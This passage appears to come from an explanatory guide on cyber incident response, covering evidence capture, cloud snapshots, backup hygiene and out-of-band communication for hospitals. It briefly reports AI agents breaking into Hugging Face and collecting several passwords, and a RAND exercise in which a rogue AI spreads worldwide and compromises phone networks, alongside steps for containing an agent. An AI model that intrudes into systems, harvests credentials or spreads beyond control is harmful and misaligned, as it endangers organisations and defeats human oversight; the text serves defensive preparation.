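Responders rarely have time to copy everything. Suppose 40 of the hospital's servers have failed, and one technician needs half an hour to copy the memory and disk of each. Two technicians would need ten hours to copy all 40, but only one hour to copy four. CISA recommends copying a sample, but if an intruder entered through one server, a random sample of four would have only a 10% chance of including it. The technicians should start with the server that failed first and the one that controls user accounts, and save any logs that newer entries will soon overwrite.

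If a patient's life depends on a server, staff should restart it immediately and write down what they did and when. In a cloud service, they can often take a snapshot of the disk, which investigators can study while the service is being restored. The snapshot usually leaves out the contents of memory, so it preserves only part of the evidence.

An AI agent raises the same problem, because its instructions and messages may exist only in the memory of the program that runs it. Operators can cut the agent's network access and cancel its passwords and keys, then save this record before ending the program. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had collected several passwords, so cancelling one may not be enough.

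Before restoring files from a backup, staff should look for the software that let the intruder in. CISA warns that ransomware is sometimes the last stage of an older break-in. If the backup contains that software, restoring it lets the intruder back in.

### A separate means of communication

Responders need a way to talk that does not depend on the failed system. During the Microsoft outage, engineers coordinated much of the repair through Teams, one of the services that had failed. An intruder may also be reading the victim's email. FEMA suggests a telephone with no connection to the organisation, and CISA recommends phone calls, so that the intruder does not learn about the response.

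In one of RAND's runs, players pointed out that a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would probably have compromised the public telephone network too. A hospital can prepare for losing its phones by keeping a few radios, agreeing on a meeting place and choosing runners to carry messages between departments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to keep a paper copy of their isolation plan, because staff may not be able to open a file on a network they have just disconnected.
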